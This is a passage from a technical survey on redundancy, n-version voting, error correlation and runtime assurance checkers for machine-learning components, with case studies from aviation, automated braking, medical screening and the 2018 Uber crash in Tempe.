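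Stacking uses another trained model to combine the outputs of the first models. This combining model can learn, for example, that one of the first models is better at small signs and another at dirty ones. Engineers have to train it on images the first models did not learn from, because those models look more reliable on their own training data than they will on the road. The combining model is also one more learned component that can fail.

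### When there is no majority

Three models can give three different labels, and when two models disagree, there is no third to break the tie. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) describes a two-out-of-two vote, in which the aggregator passes on a label only if both networks give it. Comparing the outputs of two different networks can reveal errors, but the system then has to handle a third kind of output, "undecided".

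The right response to "undecided" depends on the system. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions Swedish railway signals that turned red when two programs disagreed, and an Airbus flap control that disconnected after a short delay.

Late outputs cause a similar problem. If the aggregator waits for every model, the system is as slow as its slowest one. With the watchdog timer that Khokhar and colleagues describe, a late output counts as a rejection. In a two-out-of-three vote, the other two models still form a majority if they agree. Reusing the late model's previous output would restore the third vote, but the aggregator would then be comparing answers about different frames. At 10 frames a second, a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres between frames.

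### Matching boxes before a vote

Object detectors are harder to combine because each produces a list of boxes, and the lists may differ in length. The aggregator first has to establish which boxes refer to the same object. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, describe a common procedure:

1. Put the boxes from all the detectors into one list.
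2. Group the boxes that have the same label and overlap enough, as measured by IoU.
3. Apply a voting rule to each group. The affirmative rule keeps every group, the consensus rule keeps groups with boxes from at least half of the detectors, and the unanimous rule keeps only groups with a box from every detector.

The matching step can lose an object. Suppose two of three detectors find a pedestrian and draw boxes of the same size, 100 pixels wide, but one box is 40 pixels further to the right. The boxes share 60 pixels of a total width of 140, so their IoU is 0.43. With a threshold of 0.5, they fall into separate groups with one vote each, and the consensus rule discards both, even though two detectors found the pedestrian. The same happens if the boxes match perfectly but one detector labels the pedestrian a cyclist.

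### Ensembles and separate versions

No single model has to be good in an ensemble built to raise average accuracy, such as a random forest. Developers judge such an ensemble as a whole and usually run it as one component. Its models may share pre-processing code and a processor, so one fault can stop or corrupt them all.

N-version designs are meant to contain the error of a single version. Each version has to do the whole job well enough to help outvote a faulty one, and a disagreement is useful because it shows that at least one version is wrong. *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (Machida, 2019) proposed such designs for learned components, using different models, different inputs or both.

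Cost used to be the main obstacle to running many versions of a component, since each extra version of a conventional program needs its own programmers. *New Wine in an Old Bottle* (Gujarati, Gopalakrishnan and Pattabiraman, 2020) points out that another version of a learned component takes more computation but no more programming, so a system could run hundreds. The benefit would depend on how many errors the versions share.

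### Independently written programs

Knight and Leveson published the classic experiment on this question in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote the same program, a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from one specification, which Knight and Leveson had revised after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

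They then ran every program on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of its 241 output values differed from those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one program from California also failed on all 323. If those two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

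The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several mistakes that others also made.

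Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence for this problem, but they did not conclude that n-version programming does not work. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. They tried 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can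 be smaller. Using a different agent often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But more than half of the single-program average comes from one program with 10,469 failures, which two sound programs can easily outvote. About 68% of the groups never failed, and the rest failed on an average of about 416 inputs. In most of the groups that failed, two members had probably made the circle mistake, so the third could not outvote them.

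### Two measures of diversity

Researchers who combine classifiers often use a pair of simple measures, which Khokhar and colleagues define as follows. The double fault is the share of inputs that both models get wrong. Disagreement is the share of inputs on which the models give different answers. In this invented example, three models read ten speed limit signs:

| Image | True limit | Model A | Model B | Model C | Majority |
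|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | **60** | **60** | 30 | **60** |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 | **50** | 30 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | **30** | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | 60 | **80** | **30** | 60 | none |
| 7 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 8 | 80 | **30** | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 9 | 80 | 80 | 80 | **60** | 80 |
| 10 | 80 | 80 | 80 | **30** | 80 |

Each model misreads three signs, shown in bold. A and B are both wrong on images 2 and 6, so their double fault is 0.2. They give different answers on images 5, 6 and 8, so their disagreement is 0.3. A and C are never wrong on the same image, so their double fault is 0. They give different answers on six images, so their disagreement is 0.6. C is therefore a better partner for A than B is, although B and C are equally accurate.

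Disagreement can mislead on its own, since a model that guesses at random often disagrees with any other model. The measure also counts images such as number 6, where the two models give different wrong answers. The double fault can also mislead, because it is low for any pair of accurate models, even if they share nearly all their few errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of similarity. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

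P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation is 1 if two equally accurate models err on exactly the same inputs, and 0 if their errors are independent. For A and B, the formula gives 0.2 = 0.09 + 0.21ρ, so ρ is about 0.52. For A and C, ρ is about −0.43.

### Varying the model or its input

*NV-DNN* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2019) applied n-version programming to deep neural networks. According to Nagao and Machida, the study separated errors that only one network made from errors that all of them shared.

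In the same year, Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, measured shared errors on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The baseline was a small convolutional network, a type suited to images, which got 109 of them wrong. Machida compared it with networks of other architectures, with other learning algorithms, and with the same network working on altered copies of the images. The last column follows from the published figures by arithmetic:

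| Second version | Its own errors | Errors shared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, noise added to the image | 128 | 93 |
| Same network, image rotated 20 degrees | 691 | 76 |
| Same network, image shifted two pixels | 393 | 70 |
| Random forest | 293 | 82 |
| Support vector machine | 296 | 73 |
| Network without convolutional layers | 155 | 56 |
| Larger convolutional network | 89 | 46 |

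If their errors were independent of the baseline's, none of these versions would share more than eight with it. The network with added noise still repeated 93 of the baseline's 109 errors. The larger network repeated fewer than half of them, partly because it made fewer errors overall. All seven versions could therefore correct some of the baseline's errors, if the system could determine when to use their outputs instead.

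A majority vote doesn't know this. The next table counts a vote as wrong when at least two of the three versions are wrong, and both votes include the baseline:

| Versions in the vote | Errors of each alone | All three wrong | Vote wrong | Vote wrong if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three algorithms | 109, 293, 296 | 66 | 193 | 15 |
| Three network architectures | 109, 155, 89 | 29 | 90 | 4 |

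Neither vote was more accurate than the best model in it. A vote fixes the best model's error when the other two are both right, but adds an error when the best model is right and the other two are both wrong. With the three algorithms, the vote corrected 20 of the baseline's errors and introduced 104 new ones. Machida concluded that diverse models are mainly useful for detecting errors. Voting may still be worthwhile in a new environment, where nobody knows which model will perform best.

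*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a measure of the shortfall, "redundancy effectiveness", which is the gain from voting divided by the gain expected under independence. The three algorithms averaged 233 errors each and their vote made 193, a gain of 40. Independence would have given a gain of 218, so the effectiveness is 18%. It is 24% for the three architectures and about 66% for the programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment, where it is high largely because of the one bad program.

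Machida also tested the models on Belgian traffic signs. The network without convolutional layers made 247 errors overall, compared with the baseline's 130, but it recognised all 45 stop signs. The baseline got three of them wrong and the larger network four, with two signs missed by both. On those two signs, a majority vote would have overruled the only correct model. Forty-five signs are too few to show that the network without convolutional layers is generally better at stop signs, but the results show that average accuracy is a poor guide to which version to leave out of a system. A system that accepted a stop sign whenever at least one model reported it would have recognised all 45, but would also have made more false stops.

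### More cameras or more detectors

An engineer who can add extra versions can run differently trained models on the same image, or run one model on images from different sensors. Nagao and Machida compared these options in a driving simulator. They ran one detector on images from up to five cameras, and up to five detectors on images from the centre camera. Each camera took 2,000 images.

They calculated the share of objects that every version got wrong, where an object can be a real one or a false report, and averaged it over the images. They also scored the combined output by mean average precision (mAP), a standard accuracy measure for detectors that runs from 0 to 1. These are the results with the consensus rule:

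| Versions | Extra cameras: wrong in all | Extra cameras: mAP | Extra detectors: wrong in all | Extra detectors: mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 0.52 | 19.4% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 15.5% | 0.44 | 9.6% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 13.3% | 0.40 | 6.8% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 11.4% | 0.39 | 5.0% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 9.7% | 0.37 | 4.4% | 0.56 |

Adding one detector halved the shared errors, and adding four cameras reduced them by about as much, but the extra cameras also made the combined output worse. The test put the extra cameras at a disadvantage, though, because Nagao and Machida scored every camera against the objects visible to the centre one, and an object appears in a different place, or behind something else, when the camera is 60 cm to the side. A system that converted all positions to a common map before matching the boxes might do better.

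Combining detectors also brought modest gains. The best single detector, RetinaNet, scored 0.59. Nagao and Machida then tested all 35 groups of three from a pool of seven detectors, and none beat RetinaNet under the consensus rule. The choice of detectors to combine mattered a good deal. Two detectors from the YOLO family, which have similar architectures, were both wrong on about 15% of objects. FCOS and SSD, which have different architectures, were both wrong on 7%, even though SSD was the least accurate of the first five detectors.

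Machida's formulas for two-version systems suggest how much an engineer could gain by varying both the model and its input. Suppose each of two models has a 20% error rate, and half of the images that one gets wrong, the other also gets wrong. Suppose also that a model that is wrong about one camera's image is wrong about the second camera's image 40% of the time. Then both outputs are wrong 10% of the time with two models sharing one camera, 8% with one model using two cameras, and 5.5% with two models that each have their own camera. If the errors were fully independent, the figure would be 4%.

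All five cameras in the simulator were of the same kind and stood within 1.2 metres of each other, so darkness or fog would affect them all. The experiment therefore does not show how much adding a radar or lidar would help, though the theory of deliberately different methods predicts the largest benefit from such sensors.

### Do more accurate models err more alike?

The largest measurements of shared error come from language models, because hundreds of them have answered the same test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement on wrong answers matters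 for a vote because a correct minority can still win if the wrong models are split between different answers.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after controlling for company and architecture, possibly because they mostly fail on questions that are hard for every model or whose answer key is wrong.

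Two models can make fewer joint errors even as their errors become more correlated. Suppose both models improve from a 20% error rate to 5%, while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The share of questions that both get wrong falls from 8.8% to 3.1%, by Gorbett and colleagues' formula. The pair is safer, but comparing the two models exposes a smaller share of the remaining errors.

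Other recent measurements also show strong dependence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three language models from different companies on 568 questions and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli that nine leading models judging other models' answers provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

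One way to make models' errors less correlated is to choose models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models that judged whether claims were true, using a simple classifier to read each judgement from the model's internal activations. Pairing models across families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates mattered at least as much as the correlation, so choosing a more diverse but less accurate partner may not improve the pair.

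These experiments test knowledge and judgement, and their numbers don't apply to camera systems. But the pattern is similar to that in Machida's experiment with digits, where the models' errors overlapped far more than they would if the models were independent, and voting did worse than the best single model.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers, which are seldom available to a system in service. They gave two models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. Counting these cases gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because the method cannot distinguish two models that accept the false claim and reject the true one from two models that are right.

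### What partial independence is worth

Ashmore and colleagues doubt that models trained on similar data can be independent, and their doubt is well supported. In every experiment here that tested for independence, the models' errors overlapped far more than independent errors would. A safety argument that multiplies two models' error rates as if they were independent therefore underestimates the rate at which both fail together, often by a factor of ten or more.

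But a second model can be useful without being independent. Suppose it serves as a checker for a yes-or-no decision, and the system rejects the output whenever the two models disagree. If both have error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, Gorbett and colleagues' formulas simplify to

coverage = (1 − p) × (1 − ρ)

If two models each have an error rate of 5%, the second exposes 95% of the first one's errors when their errors are independent, 70% when the correlation is 0.26, 48% when it is 0.5 and 19% when it is 0.8. A checker that catches half of all errors falls far short of what aviation rules require, but it may still be worth the extra computation.

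If two models are equally accurate, the second is wrong while the first is right exactly as often as the reverse, so half of all disagreements are false alarms. At a correlation of 0.5, the system rejects 4.75% of outputs, half of which were correct, and whether that is acceptable depends on the fallback.

Engineers can estimate the correlation between two detectors' errors from a few thousand labelled images if errors are common enough to count, but they cannot extend the estimate to the very low failure rates that regulators require of flight controls. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such rates, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. The correlation also depends on the images. Two detectors that err on different objects in clear weather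 may both fail in fog, so an estimate is evidence only for the conditions in which it was measured.

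## Trials of complete guarded systems

Most of the experiments so far measured a checker or a vote on stored data. A trial of a complete system runs the learned component, its checker and its fallback together, so it also shows how often the fallback takes over and what the system does then. Few such trials have published numbers. Their tasks range from one whose correct answers engineers already have in a table to one where the checker itself must interpret a camera image.

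### Collision avoidance, where the right answer is known

The developers of ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system from the engineering analysis, calculated the best advice for every combination of distance, bearing, speed and a few other values, and stored the results in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the table's memory requirement at 4 GiB or more, while a current flight management computer has about 512 MB. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes the usual neural-network replacement, an array of 45 small networks that each handle one part of the table.

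A network that gets a few entries wrong could turn a drone towards the other aircraft. In 2021 Damour and colleagues published a hybrid design that keeps the original entries wherever they could not prove the networks right. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the construction had three steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into boxes, with the table's grid values as the edges.
2. For each box, use verification tools to work out what advice the network could give anywhere inside it. A fast approximate tool goes first, and slower solvers take the boxes it leaves undecided.
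3. If the tools cannot confirm that all of this advice agrees with the table, put the box and its original entries into a much smaller table, the "safety net".

In flight, a check module looks up the current input in the safety net. If the input is there, the module rejects it before the network runs and returns the stored advice. Otherwise, it runs the network. An unnecessary rejection only uses extra memory, because the stored advice is as good as the original table's.

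Damour and colleagues carried out the proof for only one case, with the two aircraft at fixed speeds of about 260 and 245 knots and the time variable at zero. That case alone had 304,000 boxes. Their two best network designs agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time.

Christensen and colleagues rebuilt the idea for two simplified, open-source prototypes, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. Instead of proving anything about boxes, they ran the networks on every grid point and stored each point where the advice was wrong. The last row of this table follows from their figures by arithmetic (a MiB is slightly more than a million bytes):

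| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Plain list of answers, one byte per point | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues report a large saving over the 4 GiB table, but that table belongs to a bigger system than the prototypes. In the turning prototype, for instance, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. The prototypes return only one piece of advice per grid point, so a plain list could store the same advice in less than half the space for turns and about a sixth of the space for climbs and descents. A more compact format would shrink the second prototype to an estimated 20 MiB, but packing two answers into each byte would shrink the plain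 list to about 17 MiB.

The networks may still be worth using at full scale, where Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion states for each part of ACAS Xu. They warn that the sizes they report do not predict those of a production system.

The check catches every error at the grid points. When aircraft are between grid points, the prototypes use the nearest one, whose bearing can be off by more than four degrees because the grid has only 41 bearings around the full circle. Damour and colleagues' boxes have no such gaps. Neither check can detect false input. The prototypes rely on both aircraft broadcasting their positions, and if a broadcast is wrong, the network and the safety net both base their advice on the wrong position.

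### Taxiing, where other sensors can locate the aircraft

Boeing developed an experimental neural network that uses camera images to keep a self-taxiing aircraft near the runway centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested the network in simulation without a guard and found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the line or left the runway.

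Engineers at the avionics company Collins Aerospace built a runtime assurance wrapper for a network with this task, which they present in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020). Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, sets out how the parts fit together:

- The network estimates the position of the centreline from camera images, and the aircraft steers by that estimate.
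- Three checkers make their own estimates of the aircraft's sideways distance from the line. One adds up velocity readings from GPS, one finds the line in an image with conventional edge and pattern detection, and one adds up accelerations from the inertial sensors.
- A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. It prefers GPS, turns to the image if GPS is missing or less accurate, and uses the inertial sensors if it has neither.
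- A contingency manager considers where the aircraft is now and where it would come to rest. It then commands normal speed, slow or halt.

Another checker tests whether the camera images resemble the training data. It helps decide when the aircraft can recover from a slow or halt command.

The inertial checker only works for a short time. If the sensor reads 0.01 m/s² too high, the estimated position is wrong by 2 metres after 20 seconds (½ × 0.01 × 20²). *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), which analyses a taxiing drone, allows a deviation of at most 2 metres on either side, so by then the error would equal the whole margin.

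The slow command is meant to avoid unnecessary stops, since a halted aircraft blocks the runway. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft at half speed needs about a quarter of the distance to stop and can keep moving for longer while the network or the checkers improve their estimates.

Cofer's team deliberately used badly trained networks for the tests. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The checkers intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Using a bad network is a sensible way to find out whether the checkers work at all, but it cannot show how often they would interrupt a good one. Cofer reports neither an intervention rate nor a false-alarm rate.

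*Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), published by DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded the work, describes tests of the wrapper in a simulator and on a small test aircraft. The aircraft steered around an obstacle in its path. When the testers obscured the camera feed or added noise to it, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue. DARPA does not report the number of runs. Its programme manager said the technology needed important further work before deployment, including covering more hazards and making it robust to changes in the environment.

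Cofer questioned the whole approach, asking whether engineers can define checkers and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they probably can, because GPS can show that an aircraft is heading for the grass without using runway markings. But GPS accurate enough to guard the aircraft may also be accurate enough to steer it, which is the problem raised earlier for perception checkers. The published tests do not compare how well the network steers with how well the checkers could.

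The group's next system, described in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), was designed to avoid collisions between aircraft. A neural network and a conventional backup each plan a route around an intruder. The checker predicts where both aircraft would go under each plan, assesses their separation, and passes one of the plans to the autopilot. A usable alternative is therefore ready before the checker rejects a plan. The tests included a deliberately defective network and a moving storm cell.

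Formal analysis of Boeing's collision-avoidance network also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. The network did not turn away when the other aircraft approached head-on at the minimum distance. The trajectory check is designed to catch this kind of error, but it depends on predicting the other aircraft's path correctly.

An aircraft in the air cannot stop, and the camera may be its only sensor that can detect the runway. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a check from satellite navigation. A GPS receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can test whether the extra signals fit the position it has calculated. The four corners of a runway in an image provide eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, so if the network misplaces one corner, the coordinates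 may no longer fit together. The network also estimates its uncertainty for each point, and the checker uses these estimates to determine how much misfit to expect. The check cannot detect that the network has picked out a parallel runway of the same size, because all four corners would still fit together.

### Emergency braking, where the checker needs perception too

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe the most thoroughly documented of these trials. SMIRK is an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator, and its developers followed AMLAS, the safety-case method of Hawkins and colleagues. The data flow through it as follows:

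1. A radar detects an object and calculates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds, which is about 78 metres at the top speed of 70 km/h, the system examines the latest camera image.
2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the image.
3. If it finds one, a second network, the out-of-distribution check, tests whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. A set of rules rejects physically absurd results, such as a flying pedestrian.
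5. If the detection passes, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image to about 3% of its size and then rebuilds it. It learned to do this on the training images, so it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The checker rejects the detection if the rebuilding error is too large. Borg and colleagues first gave it the whole camera image, but the road and sky obscured the differences between objects, so they cropped the image to the detected box. They also turned off the check for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were unreliable. The system permanently ignores any object it has rejected.

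The fallback is to do nothing and leave the braking to the driver. Borg and colleagues justify this with their hazard analysis, arguing that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but can do nothing about a car that brakes hard for no reason. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because emergency braking matters most when the driver has not noticed the pedestrian.

The checker examines only detections, so it cannot recover a pedestrian the first network has missed, and each correct detection it rejects becomes another miss. Borg and colleagues measured both effects on two sets of simulated images. The developers used the first set themselves, and a separate team used the second, which showed different pedestrians. These are the results within 80 metres, where a false detection is either a plain shape that the network took for a person or a badly placed box, and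 the last row follows by arithmetic:

| | Developers' test set | Independent test set |
|---|---|---|
| False detections without the checker | 444 | 330 |
| False detections with the checker | 13 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians without the checker | 173 | 210 |
| Missed pedestrians with the checker | 193 | 2,972 |
| Rejections that were justified | 96% | 10% |

The checker removed more than 90% of the false detections on both sets. On the independent set it also discarded 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres of the car. The miss rate within that range rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still within the permitted 7%.

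About 92% of the new misses were images of men, and the only man in the independent set was a construction worker. The training images showed two men and a woman in casual or office clothes. The pedestrian detector coped with the change, but the autoencoder apparently treated the worker as novel, which was correct only in the narrow sense that the training images included no construction workers. The earlier experiments showed the same weakness in novelty detection, but in this system it results in a failure to brake.

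Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but one of these results is doubtful. Their specification allows the system to miss a pedestrian two or more times in at most 1% of five-frame sequences. With the checker, this happened in 2.3% of sequences, compared with 0.13% without it. The results table lists this as a pass because it uses a limit of 3% instead of 1%.

In the driving tests, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and prevented 23 collisions. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had hardly slowed from 16 m/s when it hit them. In the other, the car slowed from 11 to about 3 m/s before impact. In 13 further scenarios with a plain shape, the car never braked for the shape. The construction worker appeared in four of the 38 scenarios, and the car braked for him each time.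 Borg and colleagues then repeated all 38 with small random changes, again successfully.

These numbers are small. Even if the 26 runs with shapes were a random sample of everything the car might meet, they would be compatible with unnecessary braking in up to 11% of cases, at 95% confidence. They were not a random sample, because the simulated world contained only a country road in clear daylight, with no traffic, at most one pedestrian and a few geometric solids. Borg and colleagues point out that nothing appears in a simulated scene unless someone puts it there, so the checker was never tested with a deer, a cyclist or a plastic bag.

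### Medical scans, where the fallback is a clinician

In medicine, a doubtful output can go to someone who can do the whole task. CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, decides for each scan whether to accept a diagnostic model's answer or defer to clinicians. It uses the model's confidence score and past cases for which it has the score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis, but not the scan itself. For example, if the model was right in 85% of past cases with a similar score and the clinicians were right in 92%, CoDoC defers to the clinicians.

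This rule accounts for how well the fallback handles the rejected cases, which a fixed confidence threshold does not. The fallback's performance on those cases had a large effect in the earlier calculation of fallback errors.

In British breast cancer screening, two readers assess each mammogram and settle disagreements by arbitration. Compared with this practice, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives at the same rate of missed cancers and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial models tested.

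All of this came from past records, in which clinicians had given their opinions during ordinary work on cases that no machine had selected. Readers who receive only the scans for which a model's output is uncertain might become more careful, or might tire faster. CoDoC also accepts the model's errors when they come with a score at which the model is usually right.

### What the guards cost, and whether the benefit survived

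| System | What the check relies on | How often the fallback was used | What happened to the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance prototypes | A list of known errors | 0.35% and 2.2% of grid points | No memory saved over a plain list |
| Taxiing | GPS, inertial sensors, conventional vision | No published rate | Not compared with steering by the checkers |
| SMIRK | A learned model of familiar images | 2.0% of detections within 80 m | Kept in the simulated drives |
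| CoDoC | Confidence scores and past results | About a third of the clinical workload remained | Fewer false positives and less work |

The usage rates have different denominators, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. A drone does not visit all grid points equally often, so it could spend much of a dangerous encounter at the 2% of points that the networks get wrong.

The checks that need no perception are the easiest for engineers to verify. But in those systems a table, a GPS receiver or a conventional planner already provides all or much of the answer, so the learned component is harder to justify. SMIRK needs its network because its radar cannot recognise a person, but the only available check on that network was another network with blind spots of its own. CoDoC avoids this dilemma because its fallback is competent and practical to use, which depends on having hours instead of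 seconds to read a scan.

Flight tests of runtime assurance have gone further with conventional functions than with learned ones. In NASA tests that Ancel (2024) reports, onboard software detected hazards and commanded the aircraft to manoeuvre, but it guarded a conventional off-the-shelf system. For learned perception at level A, the strictest assurance level, aviation has not yet moved beyond paper designs. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) analyse a hypothetical system with three cameras that would line an aircraft up with the runway after touchdown. They assume level A to test their safety arguments.

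More runs at the same airfield would not establish how often the system would fail in future use. A thousand taxi runs without an incident would support a failure rate below about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence, but only if the runs were independent and representative of future use. Runs on one runway in one week share the same markings, surface and weather. Cofer's network, which was trained on morning data, could have passed any number of morning runs without showing how it would perform in the afternoon.

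## Accidents and the record of deployed systems

Automated cars on public roads have encountered far more situations than any trial could stage. When one injures somebody, investigators can sometimes reconstruct what each component did to within a fraction of a second. Detailed public records exist for two crashes, one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and one in San Francisco in 2023. In both, the sensors detected the person before the impact, and investigators found no broken hardware. The harm came from how the components passed information to each other and from the emergency responses designers had chosen.

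### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own self-driving system added, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), traces what the system did.

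The system labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from where that type of object usually goes and where this one had been. For example, it expected a bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. It did not assume that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk, but it could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's movement if the label stayed the same. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions.

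| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | System's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
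| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans to slow gradually |

The system never labelled her as a pedestrian. After each change of label it had only one position for her, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to show movement, the system treated her as travelling along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. Tracking aggregates evidence over time, and resetting it at every change of label discarded the most useful evidence, a series of positions leading across the road.

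This left the car too little distance to stop. Within the braking limits Uber had set, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, but only about 22 metres away when the system recognised the emergency.

Uber had programmed the system to wait at that point. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, the system delayed braking for one second. In that time it could verify the hazard and look for another path, or the employee could take over. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could have made the car brake violently and unnecessarily. But the system did not alert the employee when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision when the delay ended, the system would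 sound an alert and slow the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

Braking at once within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph, ignoring any delay in the brakes themselves. Uber later allowed braking force to build up four times as fast. At that rate, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. The limit on how quickly braking force could build up therefore mattered as well as the one-second delay.

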